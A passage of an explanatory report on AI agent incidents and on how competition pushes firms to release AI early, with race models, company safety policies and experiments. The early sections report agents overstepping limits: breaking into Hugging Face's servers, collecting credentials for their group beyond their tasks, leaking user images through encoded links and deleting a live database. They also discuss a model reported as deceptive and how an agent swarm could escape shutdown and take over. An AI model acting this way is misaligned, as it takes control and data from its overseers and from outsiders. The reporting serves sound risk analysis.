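| AISI, July 2026 | Test | Mostly one, whose accounts later agents reused | None found | Up to 3 days | Persistence on a hard task, with open internet access |
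| Anthropic's simulations, disclosed from July 2026 | Test | Separate runs | Unauthorised access to outside systems | Found in a later review | Unintended internet connection |
| False police tip, July 2026 | Test | One | A false report, marked as spam | Police informed after 81 days | Gap in the instructions |
| ChatGPT users' images, disclosed September 2026 | Internal use | Several | Private images posted online | No date given | Still under review |
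| Replit, July 2025 | Product | One | Live database deleted, then restored | Found by the user | Access to live data |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Internal use | One | 13-hour interruption to one service | No time given | Disputed: the agent's action or excessive permissions |

### What these cases cannot show

Two of the seven cases come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Their agents may fail more often, or the companies may only run more tests, keep better records and publish more of what they find. Companies can choose whether to disclose most incidents. Even where the law requires reports, it may not cover unreleased models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the internal model that carried out most of the breach. A business whose agent deletes a customer list has little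 reason to tell anyone except, perhaps, the customers.

The table also leaves out failures that nobody noticed. OpenAI's agents attracted attention because they broke into a company with a capable security team and then attacked OpenAI itself. More details came from outside OpenAI two months later. *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes a report that the agents had created nearly a million links carrying encoded information. OpenAI responded that the findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating.

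There is also no count of uneventful use to compare with the failures. The closest is Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, which found four incidents, or about one for every 120 million transcripts. In AISI's exercise, one in five runs with an Anthropic model went wrong. The rates differ so much because most transcripts record work in which an agent had no opportunity to attack anyone, while AISI gave its agents a hard hacking task, an open internet connection and no filters. A firm choosing an office agent would want a rate for agents with similar permissions doing similar work, and neither figure provides one.

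The tests probably overstate how dangerous the same models are in products. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that an agent's tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with a product's harness and standing instructions. But products run far more often than tests, and a behaviour that is 100 times rarer per task would still occur ten times as often if people ran 1,000 times as many tasks.

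### Could a swarm take over the internet?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, gave the personal view that the incident was a major warning shot and possibly the last. SecurityWeek's *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly find it plausible that AI could break away and pursue its own agenda.

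Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, and other critics reply that the agents pursued goals that people had set, in badly secured test systems. Much of the evidence supports their point about goals. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and AISI concluded that its agent was trying to complete its assigned task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way its owner never wanted.

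The critics' description is only partly reassuring, because an agent can do great damage while pursuing an ordinary goal. The description also becomes less accurate as the July incident goes on. People set the original tasks, but some agents stopped working on them and began collecting access and credentials for the group, a goal no person had set. OpenAI's test environment was badly secured, but the agents also broke into Hugging Face's production servers.

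Amodei's forecast, however, requires much more than a break-in. A swarm that took over the internet would have to keep running on computers it had obtained for itself after its owners tried to stop it. The July agents depended on OpenAI's computers. Activity on the message board fell sharply once many of their runs had ended, including the runs of all the main attack coordinators Wijk and colleagues identified. OpenAI could then shut down the remaining tests and lock away the model. Agents that copied themselves to outside machines, found a way to pay for computing power and resumed work after a shutdown would be much stronger evidence for the forecast, which runs until September 2027. None of the incidents in the table involved all three, although the July agents gained control of other people's servers, one of the first things such a swarm would need.

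## When does competition lead firms to release too early?

Rivalry can push a firm to release an agent before finishing its safety checks. Whether it does depends on what the firm gains by shipping first and what it loses when something goes wrong. A small example with invented numbers shows how the two combine.

### Two firms and one market

Two firms are about to launch similar office agents in a market worth 100. If they launch at the same time, each earns 50. If one skips its safety tests and ships first, it earns 70 and its rival earns 30. An untested agent has a 20% chance of causing a serious accident and a tested one has a 2% chance. An accident costs the maker 60 in refunds, repairs and lost customers.

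If both firms test, each can expect 50 minus 2% of 60, which is 48.8. The table shows what one firm can expect in each case.

| | Rival tests | Rival ships untested |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 48.8 | 28.8 |
| Firm ships untested | 58 | 38 |

Each firm gets a higher payoff by shipping without testing, whatever its rival does, so both do it and each ends up with 38 instead of 48.8. This is a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its safety effort because the others may lower theirs, and all end up worse off. It can happen even when neither firm is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

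Both firms would test if accidents cost them enough. Skipping the tests gains a firm 20 in sales but raises its risk of an accident by 18 percentage points, so it breaks even when an accident costs it 20 ÷ 0.18, or about 111. Above that, testing pays better whatever the rival does. Suppose an accident also does 200 of harm to other people, for example by leaking their data. If the firm had to cover that too, each accident would cost it 260. It would then earn 18 if it alone skipped the tests, compared with 44.8 if both firms tested, so both would test.

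Both firms would also test if the advantage of shipping first were smaller. If the first firm to ship earned 60 and the second 40, going first would gain a firm only 10. That is less than the 10.8 that skipping the tests costs on average when accidents have their original cost of 60.

Firms can also release too early without any competition. A firm with the whole market to itself would skip the tests if it would lose more than 10.8 from the delay, although the tests prevent 46.8 of expected harm, counting harm to others. In a preliminary paper, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) likewise splits the loss from early release into a part that comes from ignoring harm to others, which a monopolist does too, and a part caused by competition, which comes from trying to get ahead of a rival.

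### The original race model

Economists have modelled patent races since the 1970s. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, applied the idea to teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. In their model, each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, every team suffers a disaster.

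The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team cuts safety until the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the added risk. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, this happens at

s = μ / (e × n),

where s is the safety level (never more than 1), n is the number of teams, e is their enmity, and μ is the most that capability can add to a score.

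Suppose μ is 1, so that the most capable team possible gains as much from its skill as it would from abandoning safety altogether. Two teams with full enmity then each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the risk is 80%. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, they take every precaution and the risk falls to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capability. For two teams with full enmity, this knowledge raises the risk from 50% to 67%, because a team with a narrow lead knows it has to cut safety to stay ahead.

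These percentages depend on the assumption that there is one prize, one choice of safety and one disaster that ends everything. Software firms, however, release new versions all the time, and the second-best accounting program still has customers.

### Similar products, and waiting for a rival to go first

A newer model by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, is closer to ordinary software. Two firms each decide whether to launch now or spend a period testing first. Launching reveals whether a product is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm pays for part of the harm and withdraws the product, which prevents further harm. If it is safe, the firm keeps more than half the market when its rival launches later.

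To illustrate the model, suppose testing finds every flaw and a safe product, sold alone, earns 100 in each of two periods. Each firm's product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and an accident costs the maker 470. A firm that launches immediately and alone can expect to lose 14 in the first period (80% of 100 minus 20% of 470). But if its rival follows, the head start lets it keep 70% of the market instead of 50%, a gain of 20.

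The firm collects that gain only if both products turn out to be safe. If their flaws are unrelated, this happens 64% of the time and the head start is worth 12.8, less than the expected loss of 14, so a firm that expects its rival to wait will wait too. If the two products share all their flaws, both are safe 80% of the time and the head start is worth 16. Each firm then launches immediately, whatever it expects the other to do.

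Choi and colleagues find that firms are more likely to release too early when their technologies are alike. Most agent products depend on three model families. Sharing models makes correlated failures more likely and may also lead firms to release too early.

A second outcome is possible when the flaws are unrelated. A firm that expects its rival to launch immediately will launch too, because two firms that split the market also split the first-period loss, leaving each with 7. Choi and colleagues attribute this race to the fear of missing out. It is easier to prevent than the race in the first example, since neither firm gains by launching if it trusts the other to wait. Reliable announcements of launch dates might be enough to prevent it.

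Competition can also make firms release too late. If testing is poor and the products are alike, a launch is the best way to learn whether either is safe, and each firm would rather let the other take the risk. Fewer firms then launch than would maximise their combined profit. For instance, when a rival's browser agent leaks data, a firm learns something about its own agent without taking the risk itself. In the model, as the chance of an unsafe product rises, firms go from racing to waiting for each other. At the highest risk, no firm launches in the first period, whether or not they coordinate.

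### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

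Racing can be rational even when winning brings an expected loss. In another invented example, the first AGI has a 50% chance of earning its maker 100 and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 150. Winning is worth −25 on average. But a firm that drops out while its rival continues still faces the catastrophe, and expects to lose 75. If it stays in with an even chance of winning, it expects to lose only 50. Dziuda gave the same reason for racing to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school: "Because other firms are racing." This may also explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions, since a rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to keep up.

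The example assumes that the rival continues regardless, and the models differ most on this assumption. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), firms race however large the catastrophe would be. The loss is the same whoever causes it, so it doesn't affect a firm's choice between moving first and letting its rival do so.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Danger arises when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, which advances at a steady rate. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and a leader that gets too far ahead pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. A firm benefits from restraint in this model because restraint lowers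 the danger and the rival also has reason to hold back.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, whereas in the 2013 model information about rivals made things worse. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level only once, so they use the information to decide how much safety to cut. Firms that meet repeatedly can use it to notice when a rival speeds up, and a rival that expects a quick response has less to gain from doing so. The two online shops kept their prices high without an agreement in the same way.

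The models also differ on whether more competitors make things worse. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing an industry among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. But Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that the danger comes from having a second competitor at all, and that further competitors make everyone less reckless. Theory therefore gives no general reason to think that merging AI companies would make them safer.

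*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how much of the hurry comes from the prize, separately from the shared danger. In the main scenario, three racing labs finish the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power used for research would extend this to 69 months and reduce the risk to 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate the real risk.

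Racing labs take more risk than they would under a common limit, both because they compete for the prize and because each ignores the danger it creates for others. In Gan's analysis, removing the competition first closes over 90% of this gap in risk. Removing it second closes less, and the average over the two orders is 65%. That average is 44% when the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

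These models of competition describe developers of the most advanced AI, and the shared catastrophe they assume poorly describes smaller failures, such as an agent misfiling invoices. They are still relevant to everyday software, because an office-software firm that tests its own product thoroughly may be building on an AI model that one of those developers rushed to release.

### An experiment with 338 people

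Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers 338. Each person played a company competing against one other company. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

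A winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that people would play safer with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, and that a person's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 90% and 60% groups both played unsafe about 56% of the time. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, did so 64% of the time. The difference was small to moderate and not statistically significant in the regressions that controlled for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. Nationality could matter, since 67 of the 97 people in the 10% group were South African, compared with 24 of the 105 in the 60% group.

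The rules may partly explain why the higher maximum had so little effect. In a nine-round race against someone who always played safe, a single unsafe choice would win the whole prize. Even with the 90% maximum, that choice carried only a 10% risk of a setback.

The clearest pattern appeared in analyses the researchers had not planned. The odds of playing unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. But some pairs may simply have contained two people who liked to play unsafe. In the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the figure fell to about 1.3 and just missed statistical significance.

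The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. Falling behind had a significant effect in only one of the two most complete versions of the main analysis, and only when both players had just played safe.

The experiment also can't show that competition made people less safe, because nobody played without a rival for comparison. Unsafe choices could harm only the person who made them, whereas a company's accident may mostly harm others. Participants were playing for £2 and didn't have lawyers, investors and a reputation to think about, as a company's board does. The experiment does lend some support to models in which competitors respond to each other's behaviour rather than weighing the risk alone.

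### Do first movers keep their customers?

The first example assumed that shipping first was worth 20% of the market, but evidence on customer loyalty suggests that this advantage varies a great deal. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of AI chat assistant users, 82.4% used two or more models and 52.9% three or more. People who already use several assistants can easily move to a better one. The respondents were unusually interested in technology, though, so the general public may be more loyal.

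*State of AI* (2026) examined usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models. Most users of a model soon left it. Those who stayed tended to be people whose problem the model was the first to solve, and they stayed because they had built their own systems around it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out that OpenRouter attracts developers who want to be able to switch. Large companies that have tested a model within their own systems are slower to switch.

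Customers may be less likely to leave an agent than a chatbot. Choi and colleagues note that a personalised agent learns its user's habits and preferences, and that the user would lose this personalisation by switching. A firm that releases an agent early can also use corrections from its users to improve it.

But the OpenRouter evidence suggests that the lasting advantage goes to the first product that solves the customer's problem, which need not be the first on sale. An agent that gets one invoice in five wrong hasn't solved it, so testing for such errors helps a firm compete. Security is different, because an agent can process every invoice correctly and still follow a malicious instruction in an email. A customer would notice the accurate work immediately but might never learn of the weakness. Competition may therefore encourage firms to test accuracy thoroughly and neglect security.

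Loyal customers can also reduce the pressure to hurry. A company that has run its accounts on one program for ten years is unlikely to leave just because a competitor releases an agent three months earlier. The established supplier therefore has time to finish its tests, while a start-up without customers may feel it has to release before its own are done.

### Who pays when an agent fails?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead firms to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, because safety is hard to separate from product quality. The argument is strongest when the harm falls on the customer. Replit, for example, promised changes after its agent deleted a user's database. The paper also predicts that firms will neglect rare catastrophes, because the research needed to prevent them does little to help a company compete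 for the market in the short term.

Many harms from interacting agents also fall on people who never chose the product. When a traveller's assistant turned down a free hotel room, the traveller's employer paid. Pricing software is a harder case because the buyer may profit from the harm. A shop whose agent keeps prices high has no reason to complain to the agent's maker, and the shoppers who pay more aren't the maker's customers.

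Testing may also do less to prevent such harms. In the first example, tests cut the risk of an accident from 20% to 2%. Suppose instead that most accidents come from contact with other firms' agents, so testing the agent alone only cuts the risk to 15%. Skipping the tests would then be profitable as long as an accident cost the maker less than 400, so a firm would ship early even if it bore the full 260 of harm. Better tests that included other firms' agents would lower that threshold.

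How much of a product's harm the firm should bear is partly a legal question. Choi and colleagues calculate that a firm should bear less than the full harm whenever customers gain more from the product than they pay for it. A firm that bore all the harm but received only part of the benefit would be too cautious.

### Can the maker repair it later?

Being able to fix faults after the sale gives software firms another reason to release early. Once a firm has written a fix, sending it to a million customers costs little more than sending it to one. *Sell First, Fix Later* shows that a vendor therefore has an incentive to release early with more faults and fix them later, and that this incentive is stronger in a larger market.

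Customers may be better off as a result. In the 2003 version, Arora, Caulkins and Telang find that a monopolist releases a product with fewer faults but later than would be best for society. Under competition, the firm that offers customers more value enters the market earlier, with a product that has more faults at first but better support afterwards. An early release is premature only if the harm its faults do before they are repaired outweighs the benefit of having the product sooner.

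Much of an agent product runs on the supplier's computers, where the supplier can repair it without customers having to install anything, as Microsoft did when it fixed the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot. But the repair took about four months, and an attacker who had found the flaw first could have spent that time stealing files.

Repairing an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. Deleted data may be restored from a backup, but leaked data can't be made secret again, and a payment to a criminal often can't be recovered. Some weaknesses can't be fully repaired, and OpenAI expects prompt injection to remain one of them. Embedded agents that only prepare drafts are much better suited to early release, because a person can discard a bad draft while the maker works on the fault.

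Cheap repairs can make a race more likely. Suppose they halve an accident's cost to the maker, from 60 to 30. Skipping the tests then costs a firm only 5.4 on average, so a head start worth 10 is enough to start a race. The public may still gain if the harm to others also halves, but otherwise it has more accidents and no compensating benefit.

### When does caution pay?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) says that market forces, like liability and regulation, can give companies a reason to develop AI responsibly. In the first example, a small market effect would be enough. If cautious buyers waited for a tested agent, so that the first firm to ship got 60 instead of 70, both firms would test.

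Some buyers already behave this way. Many firms limit customer-facing agents to narrow tasks, and few plan to use agents without human oversight. A supplier that wants to sell to a bank therefore benefits from showing that its agent stays within its permissions. An untested agent that arrives early may wait months for the bank's security team to approve it while a better-documented rival catches up.

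Reputation can also discourage early release when firms compete repeatedly. Suppose the two firms in the first example expect to keep launching new agents against each other. If one skips its tests, it gains 9.2 on that launch. If its rival responds by never testing again, both firms lose 10.8 on every later launch. If the chance of each further launch is above 46%, the expected later losses outweigh the gain, and both firms can do best by continuing to test.

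Both arguments require that buyers and rivals can see who has tested. Staufer and colleagues found that developers had published little about the safety of their agents as of the end of 2025, so buyers and rivals mostly couldn't tell. A careful firm that publishes nothing looks the same as a careless one, so it earns no extra sales and can't reassure its rivals. An accident may also damage trust in agents generally. The firm that caused it then bears only part of the lost business, and careful competitors bear the rest.

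The pressure to hurry should therefore vary between products. An invoice agent inside an accounting program serves customers who already use that program and produces drafts they can check, so its maker has little to gain from skipping tests. The maker of a browser agent that shops and pays has to win users in a new market, and some of the agent's mistakes cannot be undone or harm websites that never agreed to deal with it. Users who get a quick and convenient service may not notice these mistakes, so competition for users gives the maker little reason to reduce them.

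## Have companies cut safety checks because of their rivals?

In theory, a rival can give a company a reason to skip safety checks. Showing that this has happened takes evidence that a company shortened or dropped a check, that it did so because of a rival, and that it then released a product that the full check would have delayed or changed. Each of these needs separate evidence. A company that has automated its tests may finish sooner without testing less. Another may blame competitors for a cut it made to save money. And a product that went through a hurried test might have passed the full one anyway.

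Outsiders can see when a company releases a product and sometimes that it has changed a safety check, but they can hardly ever see why. One exception is Anthropic, which rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and gave the behaviour of other developers as the reason.

### A promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon. The early versions set out levels of capability and the protections a model would need at each one. If a model was about to reach a level before the protections were ready, Anthropic would pause development and release. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

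The promise always had an exception. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its own protections if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also make the case to the US government for regulation. This exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be binding.

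Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to alone. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It will also publish a list of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. Security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model is now among the industry recommendations.

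Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on every developer, so a company that pauses alone may not reduce it. If the others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor quotes an executive who told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

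One weakness of the argument is that any developer can use it. A company only has to believe it is more responsible than its rivals, and most probably do. If they all reason this way, none pauses, and they end up like the two firms that each skip their tests because the other might.

The change is only partial evidence of a race. Anthropic clearly made it because of a rival, but it only partly counts as dropping a safety check, because the company gave up a promise about future protections and kept the ones it had. The change also doesn't show that any product came out early.

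The timing is a reason for suspicion. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out confidently that its models had crossed the next threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a full case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Version 3.0 has no such obligation. But Anthropic was already doing much of the work that the obligation would have required. It had just published a report on that risk for Claude Opus 4.6, even though it judged the model to be below the threshold.

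### How critics read the change

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but now view it more favourably. They still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the promise would have brought scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A pause would also have warned everyone else more credibly than a report that admits the risk is too high while the product stays on sale. Companies that copied Anthropic's framework may now weaken theirs without adding the new reports.

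They argue in Anthropic's favour that its alternatives were worse. It could have kept the promise and paused, but then it would have fallen behind. Or it could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to play down how much risk its own models added. The old policy's thresholds had a similar flaw. Reaching one could trigger costly protections or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had done so. Williams and Freund had in any case doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company won't keep, though they add that some people now trust Anthropic's commitments less.

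Their other complaint is that Anthropic largely assesses itself, since it sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. Later versions of the policy have changed this a little. Since April 2026 the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which advises the board on changes to the policy, has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July, however, Anthropic stopped promising to show the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises to show them to at least 200 employees.

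### When Anthropic still promises to wait

An appendix to the policy covers competitors. It applies mainly to "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
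- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good.

If a single competitor finds a better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

That leaves out what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. If he is right, a clear lead is rare. Strong evidence about every competitor is even rarer, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

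The conditional promise is still worth something, because a rival that makes its precautions visible brings Anthropic closer to having to match them.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It keeps the two promises and also says the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, though this doesn't oblige it to pause. Anthropic introduced this point in April as a clarification, since nothing in version 3.0 had stopped it from pausing.

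The difference began to matter in practice in November, when Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), that it had met its threshold for automated research. The threshold is met, roughly, when AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based the decision on what it expects from future models rather than on observations of current ones. The evaluator METR had calculated from the company's unredacted summer figures that progress was already 1.97 times as fast, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not yet been crossed.

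Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to more security research, fuller records of its own AI development and systematic tests of how its models behave. Anthropic recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. The old policy required stronger protections of this kind before Anthropic could go ahead, unless it used the exception. Anthropic has since redefined the threshold, so nobody can say exactly what the old rules would have required in November 2026.

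### OpenAI's clause and the reports of shorter tests

OpenAI made its own allowance for rivals in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. It updated its *Preparedness Framework*, which deals with severe risks from advanced models, to state that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the "may adjust" sentence.

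OpenAI has a requirement that it may lower if a rival behaves badly, whereas Anthropic makes a more modest commitment and raises it if rivals behave well or fall far behind. OpenAI's version has an advantage for outsiders, because the company has to announce any cut. Anthropic can decide against a recommended protection without breaking a promise, although its risk reports should explain why it went ahead without it.

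OpenAI's condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because several companies could each meet it while together lowering the standard of the whole industry. If one company releases a model with poor safeguards and four others then each relax theirs a little, each of the four can truthfully report that its own change made hardly any difference. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it had met the condition. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice, with a board committee overseeing them.

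Google DeepMind's chief executive and Anthropic's leadership both suggested in early 2026 that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor.

In the same month as OpenAI's clause, the Financial Times reported a more direct sign of cut corners: OpenAI had shortened its safety testing. The Decoder described the company's reviews as significantly shorter than at the time of GPT-4. OpenAI's updated framework relied on automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews. Automation could innocently explain some of the time saved, since a program can score thousands of answers overnight.

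Automation helps less with behaviour that nobody has thought to test for. No standard test would have covered the message board that OpenAI's agents set up, and people need time to explore to find such things. The reports therefore suggest that the check was shortened, and OpenAI kept releasing models. Competition is an obvious possible reason, but shorter tests alone can't establish that it was the cause, or that longer tests would have stopped a release.

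### Agents on sale with known weaknesses

Company frameworks of this kind mostly do not cover the faults that users of everyday agents are likely to meet. Anthropic's policy deals with catastrophes, so releasing a browser agent that follows instructions in a hostile email would not breach it. Even the old promise to pause would not have kept such an agent off the market.

OpenAI released its Atlas browser despite a known weakness, prompt injection, and advises people to use the agent logged out where they can. That advice doesn't protect the shops and websites the agent visits, whose owners carry some of the risk. But if no amount of testing can remove a weakness, requiring companies to fix it before release would amount to a ban. A more useful question is whether OpenAI would have delayed Atlas to improve its defences if Perplexity had not been offering a rival browser, but no public document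 shows this.

| Case | Was a check cut? | Was a rival the reason? | Did a product come out early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | Partly: a promise about future protections | Yes, in the company's own words | Not shown |
| OpenAI's clause on competitors, April 2025 | Not by the clause itself, which only permits it | Yes, by design | Not shown |
| Shorter safety tests at OpenAI, reported April 2025 | Yes, according to press reports | Plausible, not established | Releases followed, but longer tests might not have stopped them |
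| OpenAI's Atlas browser, October 2025 | Not shown | Not shown | Released with a known weakness |

No row has a clear yes in all three columns. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because outsiders can notice a dropped check only if the company had published it, and most makers of agents publish very little about their safety testing. Competition may also influence which checks a company chooses in the first place. A firm in a hurry can choose tests that take three days and complete them all, and it would never appear in a table like this.

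### Models that companies held back

Companies have also sometimes waited even with rivals close behind. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks, a serious fault in a model meant to run agents. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

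OpenAI had already begun to tighten its rules in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face and early tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes new safeguards that guide the pace of development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, a considerable burden that OpenAI's rivals don't have to bear. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. By November, OpenAI was acknowledging in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

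On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If a company leads by three months, six weeks is nearly half its lead. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

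Investors did not seem to mind the pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. This counts against the idea that shareholders always punish caution, but the evidence comes from a single morning. Rumours that weekend that Anthropic's AI had made a breakthrough against encryption may also have contributed to the rise.

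In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but argues that competition for recruits can also improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few such conversations, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. This is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and the approach can only work for practices that recruits can see. He also admits that a company influences others more when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Some safety researchers have broken with Anthropic over this.

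The delays show that a leading company can wait, but they are weaker evidence that it will do so when waiting would hurt it more. OpenAI acted after a public break-in, when another accident would have been especially damaging. Anthropic acted while critics were calling it unsafe, and it will try waiting only 14 days before it uses a much stronger model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

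Customers who restrict their agents also slow things down, because a supplier gains little by rushing out freedoms that its buyers will switch off.

### What 272 experts believe

Because few cases are documented, some researchers have asked experts for their judgement instead. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds, and between rounds could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. One of the 24 risks they rated was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for an advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems.

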